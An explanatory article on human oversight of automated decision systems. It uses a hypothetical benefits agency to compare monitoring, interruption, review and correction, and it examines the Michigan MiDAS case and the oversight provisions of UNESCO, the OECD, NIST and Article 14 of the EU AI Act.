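# Human oversight of AI systems: monitoring, interrupting, reviewing and correcting them

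## What is human oversight of an AI system?

Human oversight of an AI system consists of the arrangements people use to monitor the system, interrupt it, review its outputs and correct the wrong ones. UNESCO, the OECD, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the European Union all call for it in their texts on AI. People also usually offer it as the answer to objections to using AI for serious decisions. According to *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, the most often mentioned safety measure for high-stakes AI is having a person check the outputs before anyone acts on them.

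Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Because it is deliberate, somebody has to assign the job to a particular person, train that person and fit the role into the organisation, so a clerk who just happens to notice an odd letter is not an overseer. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes two kinds of people who typically fill the role: experts in the subject, who can judge whether an output is accurate, and people trained to spot AI failures.

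In a hypothetical example, a public agency uses an AI system to decide 1,000 benefit claims a day. The system gets 950 right and 50 wrong, refusing some people who qualify and paying some who don't. Nobody at the agency knows in advance which 50 decisions will be wrong.

### Monitoring, interrupting, reviewing and correcting

Monitoring a system means watching its behaviour and outputs for problems. The agency's overseer has a screen showing how many claims the system has granted and refused since morning, and sees at eleven o'clock that refusals are at twice their usual rate.

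Interrupting a system means halting it, suspending it or taking over from it while it is running. For example, an overseer switches off a system that processes claims, and new claims go to caseworkers instead. The disadvantage is that a claimant whose rent is due on Friday has to wait in a longer queue.

Reviewing an output means checking it before or after it takes effect. For example, a caseworker might open a claim the system refused, read the payslips and find that the system had treated a yearly income as a monthly one.

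If the mistaken refusal has not yet taken effect, the caseworker overrides it, which means replacing the system's output with a human decision. If it has already taken effect, the caseworker has to reverse it and pay the claimant the arrears.

None of these capacities can replace the others. The screen in the example reveals a sudden change, but not a steady error rate of 5 percent, because the totals look the same as they did the day before. Only someone who opens files will find those 50 errors, and finding them is useless without the power to act. Gaube and colleagues point out that an overseer needs both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the control to change it.

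Several people can share this work. In a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on a single patient. A system designer watches for a gradual decline in the model's performance over many patients, and eventually retrains it. A compliance officer, working from patient reports, can order the retraining.

### Before, during and after a decision

Some oversight happens before a system goes live. The agency could test its system on several thousand old claims whose right answers it already knows, to catch the income mistake before it harms any claimant. It could also set limits, such as never letting the system refuse a claim from someone with a registered disability. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) treat such limits as human involvement in the running system only if people can revise them in light of what the system does,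 and otherwise as ordinary design. Sometimes people can only set limits in advance. When an autonomous car brakes in an emergency, nobody can step in fast enough, but someone can adjust the sensitivity of the braking beforehand.

Work before launch takes weeks of preparation but adds almost no time per claim. However, testers find only the mistakes they think to look for.

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own privacy watchdog, describes oversight during operation as the most consequential stage because a person can still step in before the output takes effect. The person need not act within seconds. If an agency holds each day's decisions until six in the evening and a caseworker reviews them at five, the caseworker can still stop a wrong one. Baum and Laux's dividing line is whether the person can act before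 the decision takes effect, however many hours have passed.

After that point, reversal is the only option left. Appeals take little work for the agency, since it reopens only the claims that people contest. But they miss mistaken payments, because the people who receive them have little reason to complain. Audits can find these errors as well as the kind people contest, though they help future claimants more than past ones.

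Who can act also varies. The provider is the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the one that uses it. If the agency bought its system from a software company, the company is the provider and the agency is the deployer. The agency can suspend the system immediately but probably can't retrain it.

### In the loop and on the loop

A human in the loop must approve each output, while a human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself, and can step in. "Human in the loop" is the older phrase. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the person is there to prevent harm; to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises the act; and to machine learning, where the person's responses become training data. As a result, people from different fields misunderstand each other when they use it.

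Instead of relying on the loop terms, Baum and Laux ask what happens if the person does nothing. If the person is in the loop, no decision is issued, but if the person is on the loop, the decision is issued anyway. Suppose the agency's only overseer is off sick. In the first case 1,000 claimants wait, while in the second 1,000 decisions go out, including the 50 wrong ones. Baum and Laux argue that this difference changes the person's role in kind. An influential scale of automation levels treats it as only a small increase in automation, placing "the computer acts if the human approves" one step below "the computer acts unless the human vetoes it in time".

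The difference affects the staffing budget. Suppose a proper check of one claim takes six minutes, a caseworker works seven and a half hours a day, and 300 of the 1,000 daily decisions are refusals.

| Arrangement | Staff time per day | What it can prevent | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every claim (in the loop) | 100 hours, about 13 caseworkers | Any of the 50 errors, before it takes effect | Errors the caseworker fails to notice |
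| Approve refusals only | 30 hours | Wrong refusals | Every wrong payment |
| Watch and step in (on the loop) | 7.5 hours, one overseer | Sudden faults that show in the totals | Most of the steady 50 |
| Check a random 50 claims the next day | 5 hours | Repeats of an error, once someone finds its cause | All of that day's errors; the sample will hold two or three of them |

The top row is awkward for an agency that bought the system to save time. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* argues that with general-purpose AI, meaning systems that take over the analysis itself, an organisation saves the promised time only to the extent that its people check less. The paper grants that a narrow tool is different. If the system only produces a score, the caseworker adds knowledge the tool lacks rather than simply redoing its work.

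An overseer on the loop costs much less, but one person who tried to read all 1,000 claims would have 27 seconds for each. It therefore usually makes sense to concentrate checking where a mistake would do the most damage. In a checklist, the EDPS (2026) asks for more formal and robust oversight where the risk to people's rights is high, and accepts lighter arrangements elsewhere. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, write that welfare systems are well suited to this mix of closer and lighter oversight, but warn that it tends to fail when staff are unsure which cases to escalate and to whom.

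A fully staffed gate can also let errors through because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. This bias leads to errors of commission, where a person follows wrong automated advice, as when a caseworker confirms a refusal even though the correct payslip is in the file. It also leads to errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a caseworker passes a forged document because no warning appeared. Experiments are needed to measure how large the effect is.

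This is why Baum and Laux require an overseer to have the preparation and the position to monitor the system and intervene. A person whose click the process waits for does not qualify on that basis alone. They conclude that oversight is by definition an on-the-loop role. This is stricter than ordinary usage, in which a caseworker who reads every claim carefully before approving it is overseeing the system. They allow the same person to take part in a process and oversee it, but think that a person who helps to run a process loses some of the distance needed to judge it.

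### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight. Control is operational and aims to prevent failures, either before or while the system runs. Examples are a software rule that blocks any refusal without an income record and a caseworker whose approval the system needs. Oversight either comes after the event or belongs to management and governance. It detects and repairs failures and gives people reasons to avoid the next one, so it includes audits, appeals, accident reports and legal liability. They call the two together "supervision", which is close to what most other writers mean by human oversight.

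Oversight in this narrow sense can prevent harm only by triggering a control. For example, an alarm that a system's refusals have doubled protects nobody if the person who receives it cannot suspend the system.

Manheim and Homewood think that confusing oversight with control weakens the rules that require oversight. They observe that European law, NIST's framework and the OECD's principles all use these terms and leave technical standards bodies to work out what they require. If a rule requires only that the agency have "human oversight", the agency can comply with a monthly audit. Even if the audit is honest and useful, 50 wrong decisions will still take effect every working day. If legislators wanted those decisions stopped, the rule needed to require control.

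Control and oversight also fail for different reasons, so an inspector has to know which one a system relies on. Control fails when harm occurs before a person can understand the situation and react. Oversight fails when nobody detects an error or nobody can undo it. Manheim and Homewood give the example of banks, which can often reverse a fraudulent transaction even when they catch it late. The benefits agency can pay arrears, but it can't undo an eviction. Manheim and Homewood propose that an organisation document, for each method, which risk it addresses, when it acts, what the people involved do, what it needs to work, how it can fail and when someone will check it again. They write that without public or externally reviewed documentation of this kind, a claim of oversight is indistinguishable from "performative safety-washing".

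The line between oversight and control is less clear than the definitions suggest. Manheim and Homewood class testing a system for weaknesses before launch as oversight, although it comes early and aims at prevention. They also concede that the label can depend on where one draws the system's boundary. A quality inspector who rejects faulty products oversees the system if it consists of the machine alone, but is part of its control if it includes the inspector. I think their argument about rules still holds, because it depends only on what an arrangement can stop and by when.

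### What oversight is for

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that policymakers who want a person in the process rarely say what that person should achieve. They list nine roles a human might play, some of which are meant to improve results. A person can catch factual mistakes and fit a general rule to an unusual case (accuracy), counteract a system's bias against some group (fairness), or take over when the automation breaks down, as a pilot does (safety).

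Other roles would make sense even if the person did not improve the results. Some hold that letting a machine settle an important matter in someone's life treats that person as an object, so dignity calls for a human decision-maker. Some want a person involved so that someone can be held responsible. A human can also give reasons for a decision, slow the process down, help the people affected deal with the system, serve as proof that a procedure took place, or keep a job.

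An arrangement can serve one of these purposes well and another badly. From late 2013 to mid-2015, the US state of Michigan used an automated system called MiDAS to find fraud among people who claimed unemployment benefits. It flagged 53,633 cases, according to *State review* (2016), a report by the local broadcaster Michigan Public. Many went through with no human involvement. According to Crootof and colleagues, the system sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not check, charged them with fraud, and, if they did not answer, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. When the state reviewed some of the automatic findings, 93 percent of those were wrong.

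Staff had played some part in roughly 28,000 further cases. Their involvement improved accountability, since a claimant or a court could at least ask who had handled the file, but it was a very poor check on accuracy. In an interim count of 14,454 of these cases, reported in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency had overturned 6,872, or 47.5 percent. Crootof and colleagues, relying on a news report from that August, give 44 percent.

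These figures are not enough to establish that adding a human caused the fall from 93 percent to under 50. Nobody assigned cases to staff at random, and the ones that reached a person may have differed from the start.

Even the gain in responsibility is open to dispute. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that a reviewer's approval does not shift responsibility away from the organisation that uses the system, though they note that no court has yet divided responsibility between the reviewer and the organisation. On their view, the staff in Michigan gave claimants a named person to ask for, but the agency remained responsible.

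The state's later review improved accuracy by correcting wrong findings, but it came too late to protect anyone from the original harm. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) puts the number wrongly accused at about 40,000, and those affected waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement.

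## What do UNESCO, the OECD and NIST ask for?

UNESCO is the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. The OECD is an economic organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, and NIST is the US government's agency for measurement and standards. Their three texts on AI are not legally binding, unlike the EU AI Act.

These texts do more for responsibility than for accuracy, as staff involvement did in Michigan. UNESCO is strongest on who is responsible for a decision and whom an affected person can turn to. In 2024, the OECD added a duty to be able to stop a harmful system. NIST comes closest to addressing whether the overseer does the job well.

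### UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) is mainly for governments, as lawmakers and as users of AI. It also offers ethical guidance to companies and anyone else who builds or runs an AI system. Member states apply it voluntarily. It applies to the benefits agency both as part of the state and as an organisation that runs an AI system.

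UNESCO's principle of "human oversight and determination" takes up only two paragraphs. In paragraph 35, UNESCO asks governments to ensure that people can always attribute ethical and legal responsibility, at any stage of a system's life, to a physical person or an existing legal entity. Because a legal entity is enough, the agency can take responsibility as a whole without naming an individual who answers for each refusal, but it can't blame the computer. In paragraph 68, UNESCO adds that AI systems should not have legal personality. If they did, an agency or a software company could shift the blame onto a system that has no money or job to lose.

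UNESCO infers from this that oversight should be public as well as individual. A caseworker who reads a file provides individual oversight, while bodies such as data protection authorities provide public oversight. In paragraph 62, UNESCO lists welfare among the sensitive fields where these authorities should be able to monitor a system's social and economic effects. A caseworker who checks 75 files a day may discover that one seasonal worker's claim was wrongly refused, but an authority with a year of data could discover that the system misreads seasonal workers' income in general.

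Paragraph 36 permits people to cede control to an AI system in limited contexts, as long as people make that choice and keep the final responsibility. UNESCO says that, as a rule, people should not cede life and death decisions. "As a rule" allows exceptions, but UNESCO does not list any. Emergency braking by an autonomous car is presumably an exception.

Paragraph 26, under the earlier heading of proportionality, is stricter. Where a decision may have an impact that is irreversible or hard to reverse, UNESCO calls for "final human determination", which in practice puts a human in the loop.

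This concerns the benefits agency even though it can pay arrears, because paragraph 26 depends on the impact of a decision, and a refusal can lead to an eviction. Suppose that 60 of the 300 daily refusals would go to people who are already behind with their rent. At six minutes each, a caseworker could check those 60 in six hours. But the agency first has to know who they are. If the claim form has no question about rent, the agency must either add one or have people decide all 300, which takes 30 hours a day. UNESCO's wording covers decisions "understood to have" such an impact, but it is unclear whose understanding counts, so an agency that never asks what happens to the people it refuses could claim that it did not know.

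Paragraph 38 is the most practical for a claimant. UNESCO wants people to know when a decision rests on AI, to have access to the reasons if it affects their rights, and to be able to make their case to a designated staff member who can review and correct it. The agency therefore needs to assign somebody to review these cases and give them the power to correct decisions, and a complaints desk that can only forward letters to the software company would not be enough.

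Like any appeal, this safeguard will rarely reveal payments that should not have been made. UNESCO also sets no deadline and does not ask the agency to suspend the decision in the meantime, so a claimant who wins after three months could already have lost their flat.

In paragraph 43, UNESCO asks for audit, impact assessment, protection for whistle-blowers and traceable systems. A system is traceable if someone can follow its decisions back to the data and rules that produced them. In the claim where the system treated a yearly income as a monthly one, an auditor can establish that the refusal was wrong by comparing the refusal letter with the payslips. If the agency has also kept the income figure and the pay period that the system used, the auditor can find the cause and then search for every other claim with the same mistake.

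#### The Ethical Impact Assessment

In paragraphs 50 to 53, UNESCO asks for impact assessments, in particular by public authorities. These should cover risks to human rights, set up oversight that includes external review, and be open to the public where appropriate. Before releasing systems that may threaten human rights, developers should test them, in real-world conditions if necessary. After release, public authorities should be required to monitor the systems they use.

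UNESCO published its own method, the Ethical Impact Assessment, in 2023. It is a questionnaire that officials can work through when they buy an AI system, with questions on each of the Recommendation's principles. For the benefits agency, the paragraphs on oversight lead to questions like these:

| Paragraph | Question for the agency | An answer that would be too thin |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | Which decisions could cost a claimant something that arrears can't restore, and who makes those? | "Claimants can appeal." |
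| 35 | Does the agency or the software company answer for a wrong refusal? | "The system made the decision." |
| 38 | Whom can a refused claimant write to, and can that person change the decision? | The address of a general enquiries desk |
| 43 | Can an auditor find out why the system refused a particular claim last March? | A copy of the refusal letter |
| 53 | How does the agency monitor the system, and who outside the agency reviews it? | A yearly statement from the software company |

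These questions are mostly about whether an arrangement exists, so the agency could answer all five well while its caseworkers missed most of the errors in front of them. UNESCO touches on this problem in paragraph 51, where it asks governments, companies and civil society to research the psychological effects of AI recommendations on people's autonomy in making decisions, but this gives the agency nothing to check its own caseworkers against.

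### The OECD Principles

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles for trustworthy AI and five recommendations for national policy. The OECD describes it as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It is for the governments that adhere to it and for "AI actors", meaning everyone who plays an active part in an AI system's life cycle, including organisations that only use one. It is not legally binding, but adhering governments make a political commitment to do their best to implement it. The OECD reviewed it in 2024 and concluded that governments were using it as a reference for national AI policy.

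The OECD changed the wording on oversight when it revised the principles in May 2024. In the 2019 version of principle 1.2(b), AI actors were to have safeguards "such as capacity for human determination". The current version replaces "human determination" with "human agency and oversight" and adds that the safeguards should address misuse and uses outside the system's intended purpose.

"Determination" suggests that a person makes the decision, while "oversight" can mean that a person watches. On this reading, the OECD lowered its demands. If the agency replaced the 13 caseworkers who approve every claim with one overseer at a screen, it would arguably give up human determination but keep human oversight.

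This reading is open to doubt. Both versions introduce the phrase with "such as", which makes it an example, so the OECD never required a person to decide each case. "Agency" may also add something, since it can cover a claimant's freedom to choose as well as an official's. The OECD mentions the addition about misuse in its summary of the 2024 changes, but not the change from "determination" to "oversight", so it is hard to tell whether the drafters meant to change the duty or only to use a more common term.

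The addition about misuse means the overseer now has to watch colleagues as well as the system. A caseworker might run disability claims through a system that the software company built for housing claims. A manager might tighten the system's settings in November because the year's budget is running out. In both cases the system works as its developers intended, but claimants still lose money they are entitled to.

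The more important change is the new principle 1.4(b), which calls for mechanisms, "as appropriate", to override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour. The OECD applies "override" to the whole system, so the term is closer to interrupting a system than to replacing a single decision.

The agency could suspend its system the same morning and retire it over several months, but only the software company can repair it. The agency therefore has to secure repairs in the contract, and principle 1.5(c) mentions co-operation with suppliers as part of managing risk. Stopping the system "safely" also requires caseworkers, because people then have to decide every claim from scratch. That probably takes even longer than the 100 hours a day needed to check them all. If the agency let those caseworkers go when it bought the system, it can't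 safely turn the system off.

In its summary of the revision, the OECD describes principle 1.4(b) as stopping or repairing systems "by human interaction", but the principle itself does not include those words. A software rule that suspends the system whenever refusals double would therefore satisfy it without any human overseer. This may even be an advantage, since a rule reacts faster than a person. But it means that 1.4(b) requires the ability to stop a system, and not necessarily human oversight.

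The OECD asks for less than UNESCO does when a single decision is wrong. Under principle 1.3, people adversely affected by an AI system should get information that enables them to challenge its output. Under 1.5(b), AI actors should keep the system's data, processes and decisions traceable so that they can analyse outputs and respond to inquiries. The OECD does not specify anyone who must be able to change the result, so a refused claimant could receive a clear explanation of the income mistake but have no one to ask for a correction.

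Most of these duties come with the qualification that they should be appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of the art. This could raise the standard over time, because an agency would have to keep up as researchers find better ways to oversee systems. It could also excuse an agency's poor oversight if the agency can show that oversight elsewhere is equally poor.

### NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

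NIST released its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023 for voluntary use by organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. The text is much closer to a working manual. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sets out the main part, a list of outcomes under four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, Map covers the system's purpose and setting, Measure covers testing and monitoring, and Manage covers what the organisation does about the risks it finds. Each outcome has a number, such as MAP 3.5. Organisations can adopt all of them or pick some.

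Under GOVERN 3.2, NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* asks organisations to have policies that define and differentiate the roles of the people who work with an AI system and those who oversee it. NIST calls the division of work between people and a system a "human-AI configuration". In Appendix C, these configurations range from fully autonomous to fully manual. A system can decide by itself, defer to a human expert, or give a human decision-maker an additional opinion. NIST also accepts that some systems, such as those that improve video compression, may need no human oversight.

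The word "differentiate" matters for the agency because a caseworker's job of using the system's output to settle claims is different from an overseer's job of checking whether the system and the caseworkers get claims right. If the agency gives one person both jobs without separating them, that person will probably put settling claims ahead of oversight, because late claims are easier to notice than errors.

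MAP 2.2 concerns documenting the system's knowledge limits and how people may use and oversee its output. A knowledge limit is a kind of case in which the system has no good basis for an answer. Suppose the agency's system handles self-employed people badly because they report their income once a year. They make 100 of the 1,000 daily claims but account for 30 of the 50 errors. A caseworker who checks 100 random claims would find about five errors, while one who checks the 100 self-employed claims would find 30. Either check takes ten hours, so documenting this weakness can help a caseworker find about six times as many errors in the same time.

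Under MAP 3.4, an organisation defines, assesses and documents how proficient its operators are with the system. Under MAP 3.5, it does the same for its human oversight processes. Assessment is the strongest of these requirements, since an agency can define and document a process that has never worked. However, NIST does not specify a test. An agency could report that it had assessed its oversight whether it slipped claims with known errors into the queue and counted how many its caseworkers caught, or recorded that all of them had attended a training day.

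MEASURE 2.4 calls for monitoring the system's functionality and behaviour once it is running, and MEASURE 2.6 calls for regular evaluation of safety risks. The organisation should be able to show that the remaining risk is within its own tolerance and that the system can fail safely, particularly when operating beyond its knowledge limits. For the agency, failing safely could mean that a claim with an unreadable payslip goes to a caseworker instead of being refused.

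NIST also includes response times to failures among the safety metrics. The agency can use its response time to work out how many extra refusals a delay causes. If its system normally issues 300 refusals a day, spread evenly over seven and a half hours, it refuses 40 people an hour. When refusals double, each hour before someone suspends the system adds 40 refusals.

Under MANAGE 2.4, which covers the suspension itself, the organisation should have mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use. It should also assign responsibility for this to people who understand that they have it. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, this is the control that oversight needs to prevent harm.

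The condition about intended use may not cover errors that the agency expected, though. If the software company sold the system as 95 percent accurate, then 50 errors in 1,000 claims match what the agency was told to expect. A sudden doubling of refusals would justify a shutdown under MANAGE 2.4, but a steady 50 errors per 1,000 claims might never do so. The OECD's condition, a risk of "undue harm", fits those errors better.

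NIST's MANAGE 4.1 includes "appeal and override" for individual decisions in the plans for monitoring a system after launch. MEASURE 3.3 adds that organisations should build reports and appeals from users and affected communities into their evaluations of the system. This goes beyond UNESCO's designated staff member, who corrects one claim at a time. If 30 of the 40 successful appeals in a month involve yearly incomes, the agency has found a fault that it can ask the software company to fix.

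NIST acknowledges that it knows little about the people in these arrangements. Appendix C warns that AI can amplify human biases under some conditions, so that a person and a system together make more biased decisions than either would alone. NIST also thinks that they can do better together if the organisation plans for such effects. It says researchers still need to study how far organisations empower and incentivise people to challenge AI output. It adds that data on how often people overrule a system, and why, "may be useful to collect", which is a weak request for a framework that relies on human oversight in several places.

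#### The Playbook and the Generative AI Profile

The NIST Playbook is an online companion with suggested actions for each outcome. Organisations may use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like, and NIST says the Playbook is neither a checklist nor a complete set of steps.

NIST's *Map*, the Playbook's chapter on the Map function, suggests that an organisation decide whether a system will support or replace human decisions, and document the requirements, roles and responsibilities for overseeing it. The organisation should also consider whether it needs AI at all. One question it can answer in writing is whether the person responsible for the system's decisions knows its intended uses and limitations. In many offices that person may not know them, because the manager who signed the contract has never used the system.

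In the chapter, NIST also suggests that organisations set levels of risk tolerance, allocate oversight resources to each level, and fix a maximum above which they will not deploy the system. The order matters because if the agency first decides that it can afford one overseer and then asks how much risk is acceptable, it will tend to accept whatever risk remains with one overseer. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a digest by the US privacy group EPIC, likewise treats risk criteria as a guide to where oversight resources should go.

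In July 2024 NIST added a Generative AI Profile, which applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. One of the risks it covers is "human-AI configuration", which includes several ways people can misjudge a system, including automation bias, over-reliance, emotional attachment and treating the system as if it were human. It also covers the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good output because a machine produced it.

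The agency would face this risk if the software company added a language model that summarises each claim for the caseworker. A fluent summary might list the claimant's income as 24,000 but omit that this is a yearly figure. A caseworker who trusts the summaries would then approve the refusal. Another caseworker, who once found a made-up employer in a summary, may ignore all of them, including those that correctly identify a missing document. Telling staff to be more sceptical would help the first caseworker but make the second rely on the summaries even less.

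The Profile is more useful for identifying this risk than for managing it. NIST developed it with a working group that focused on governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure, and most of the suggested actions address those four subjects. The caseworker's daily reading of summaries comes after the testing and, ideally, before any incident.

#### The state of the revision

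According to a notice on the online edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), NIST is revising the framework. It had not released a new version by early December 2026, so an organisation that wants to follow NIST still has to use the 2023 text. NIST will update the Playbook after the revision.

The revision is partly political. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. This could affect the framework's guidance on human oversight, because GOVERN 3.2, the outcome on oversight roles, belongs to a category about workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. Its wording does not mention diversity, so NIST could move it elsewhere unchanged. If NIST deleted the category, MAP 3.5 would still call for organisations to run their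 oversight according to their Govern policies, but the framework would no longer call for the policy that separates the overseer's role from everyone else's.

Dickey reports in *AI by any other name?* that a White House order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", while legal definitions stay the same for now. NIST renamed its topic page, now *Super intelligence* (2017), which still links to the framework. The new name does not change the framework's recommendations for overseers.

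Several newer NIST projects may eventually help agencies apply the framework. In April 2026 NIST published a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) describes draft templates for public documentation of AI systems, which could give a software company a standard place to state what its system can't do. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft method that organisations can use to design their own AI tests. These projects are still drafts and plans, and the outcomes in the 2023 framework have not changed.

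### The three texts compared

None of the three bodies lists the evidence that would prove compliance, so the last row of this table shows what an inspector could reasonably ask the benefits agency to produce.

| | UNESCO | OECD | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressed to | Governments first, then everyone who builds or runs AI | Adhering governments, and everyone who builds or runs AI | Organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI |
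| Monitor | Public authorities monitor the systems they use (53) | Continuous risk management (1.5) | Monitoring in operation (MEASURE 2.4) |
| Interrupt | No mechanism in the principles | Override or decommission a harmful system (1.4) | Supersede, disengage or deactivate (MANAGE 2.4) |
| Review | A designated staff member (38), audits (43) | Traceable outputs (1.5), information for people who challenge one (1.3) | Appeals (MEASURE 3.3, MANAGE 4.1) |
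| Correct | The same staff member can correct the decision (38) | Repair of the system (1.4), but no one to correct a single decision | Appeal and override (MANAGE 4.1) |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Not binding, but a political commitment | Voluntary |
| Evidence of compliance | Impact assessment, name and powers of the staff member, decision logs | Record of a successful shutdown drill, logs that can answer an inquiry | Written roles, documented knowledge limits, results of staff and process assessments |

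If the agency followed only UNESCO's text, a person would decide the claims where a mistake could make someone lose their home, and other claimants could complain to somebody with the power to help. But the agency might have no way to stop the system on the morning when refusals doubled. If it followed only the OECD's text, it could stop the system, but a wrongly refused claimant would have no designated person to appeal to. NIST's framework covers all four capacities, but the agency may choose which outcomes to adopt, and a claimant can't insist on any of them.

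A government could combine the three texts fairly easily. It could require UNESCO's designated staff member and the OECD's shutdown mechanism in the agency's rules, and make the relevant NIST outcomes a condition of the contract with the software company. The agency would then have enforceable duties, which none of the three texts creates by itself.

### How well must the overseer perform?

None of the three bodies specifies how well an overseer must perform. In paragraph 64, UNESCO calls for international standards with measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency, but these would apply to AI systems, not to their overseers. The OECD refers to context and the state of the art but gives no figure. NIST comes closest, because under MEASURE 1.2 organisations regularly assess how effective their existing controls are, including a caseworker who reviews refusals. But each organisation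 sets its own risk tolerance, so it also decides how effective the caseworker must be.

NIST has good reason not to prescribe one number, because its framework is meant for every sector and use, and a level of error that is tolerable in a film recommendation would be intolerable in a benefit refusal. That reason does not rule out making each organisation choose and publish its own number.

The choice would take some care. Suppose the agency decides it can tolerate 20 wrong decisions a day, and the system makes 50 wrong decisions and 950 right ones. The caseworkers then have to correct 30 of the 50, which is a 60 percent catch rate (the share of a system's wrong outputs that the overseer corrects). But if they also wrongly change 2 percent of the right decisions (their false override rate), they add 19 new errors. The agency ends up with 39 wrong decisions a day, almost twice its limit, although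 its caseworkers met the 60 percent target.

Counting how often people overrule the system, as NIST suggests in Appendix C, would not reveal the problem. The caseworkers changed 49 decisions, and a manager who knows that the system makes about 50 errors a day could easily conclude that they had caught nearly all of them. The reasons caseworkers record for each change would help, but somebody has to establish the right answer for each claim independently to separate the 30 good changes from the 19 bad ones.

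## What do European law and technical standards add?

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. Some of these are safety components of products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. Others are stand-alone systems that are high-risk because of their uses, which Annex III lists and which include deciding who is eligible for public benefits. When a benefits agency uses AI for this, both the agency and the company that supplies the software have duties under the Act.

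The EU AI Act requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", but like UNESCO, the OECD and NIST, it does not set a minimum share of errors that they must catch. What "effectively" means in practice may depend on a technical standard that is still a draft.

### What the provider must build

Article 14 applies mainly to the provider. Its first paragraph, in the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires a design that lets natural persons oversee the system effectively while it is in use, with suitable interface tools. "Natural persons" means human beings, so a second AI model that checks the first is not enough by itself. Testing before launch is not enough either, because oversight must be possible during use. If the system sent its decisions straight to the payments office and caseworkers could not see them, the company would be in breach however accurate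 the system was.

Under paragraph 2, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists those requirements as risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The company therefore can't sell a carelessly built system and rely on caseworkers to correct its results. Paragraph 2 also covers foreseeable misuse, as the OECD's principles do.

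Paragraph 3 lets the provider build oversight measures into the system where this is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The company could program the system to hold back any claim where the income figure doesn't fit the pay period, or it could write in its instructions that a caseworker should check every refusal. The first measure would take the company some programming time, while the second would take 30 hours of the agency's staff time a day. Since paragraph 3 allows either type, the company has a financial reason to prefer the second.

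The recitals, which explain the Act's articles, slightly favour built-in measures. *Recital 73*, as reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's page, mentions the use, where appropriate, of operational constraints that the system itself cannot override.

#### The five abilities

Paragraph 4 lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

Under point (a), they must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. If the company knows that its system handles self-employed people badly, it has to tell the agency.

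Point (b) requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, especially when the system gives recommendations and a person decides. This is a modest demand, since a caseworker can know about the bias and still confirm wrong refusals. The duty also falls on the provider, although the cause may lie with the deployer. If caseworkers have only 27 seconds per claim, the software company can add a warning to the screen but can't give them more time.

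Under point (c), overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly. If the system attaches the number 0.8 to a refusal, one caseworker might read this as an 80 percent chance that the refusal is right, and another as an 80 percent chance that the claimant qualifies. If the first reading is right, the second caseworker would probably overturn many correct refusals.

Point (d) requires that overseers be able, in any particular situation, to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A caseworker who disregards a refusal, for example, decides the claim from the documents instead. The software has to allow for all four options. If it locks a claim once it has sent the letter, the caseworker can't reverse the output without help from the company.

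Under point (e), overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. A state is safe if it neither involves nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. The system would not be in a safe state if it stopped halfway through a batch and left 400 claimants with no decision and no place in the caseworkers' queue.

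Article 14 requires the provider to make all this possible, but it doesn't require the overseer to do it well. If a caseworker had all five abilities and still approved all 1,000 decisions without reading them, that would not put the software company in breach.

#### Two people for biometric identification

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

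The word "separately" matters. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one in a hundred. But if the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict and tends to agree with it, the rate rises towards one in ten. Even reviewers who work alone may make the same mistake when two faces look very alike.

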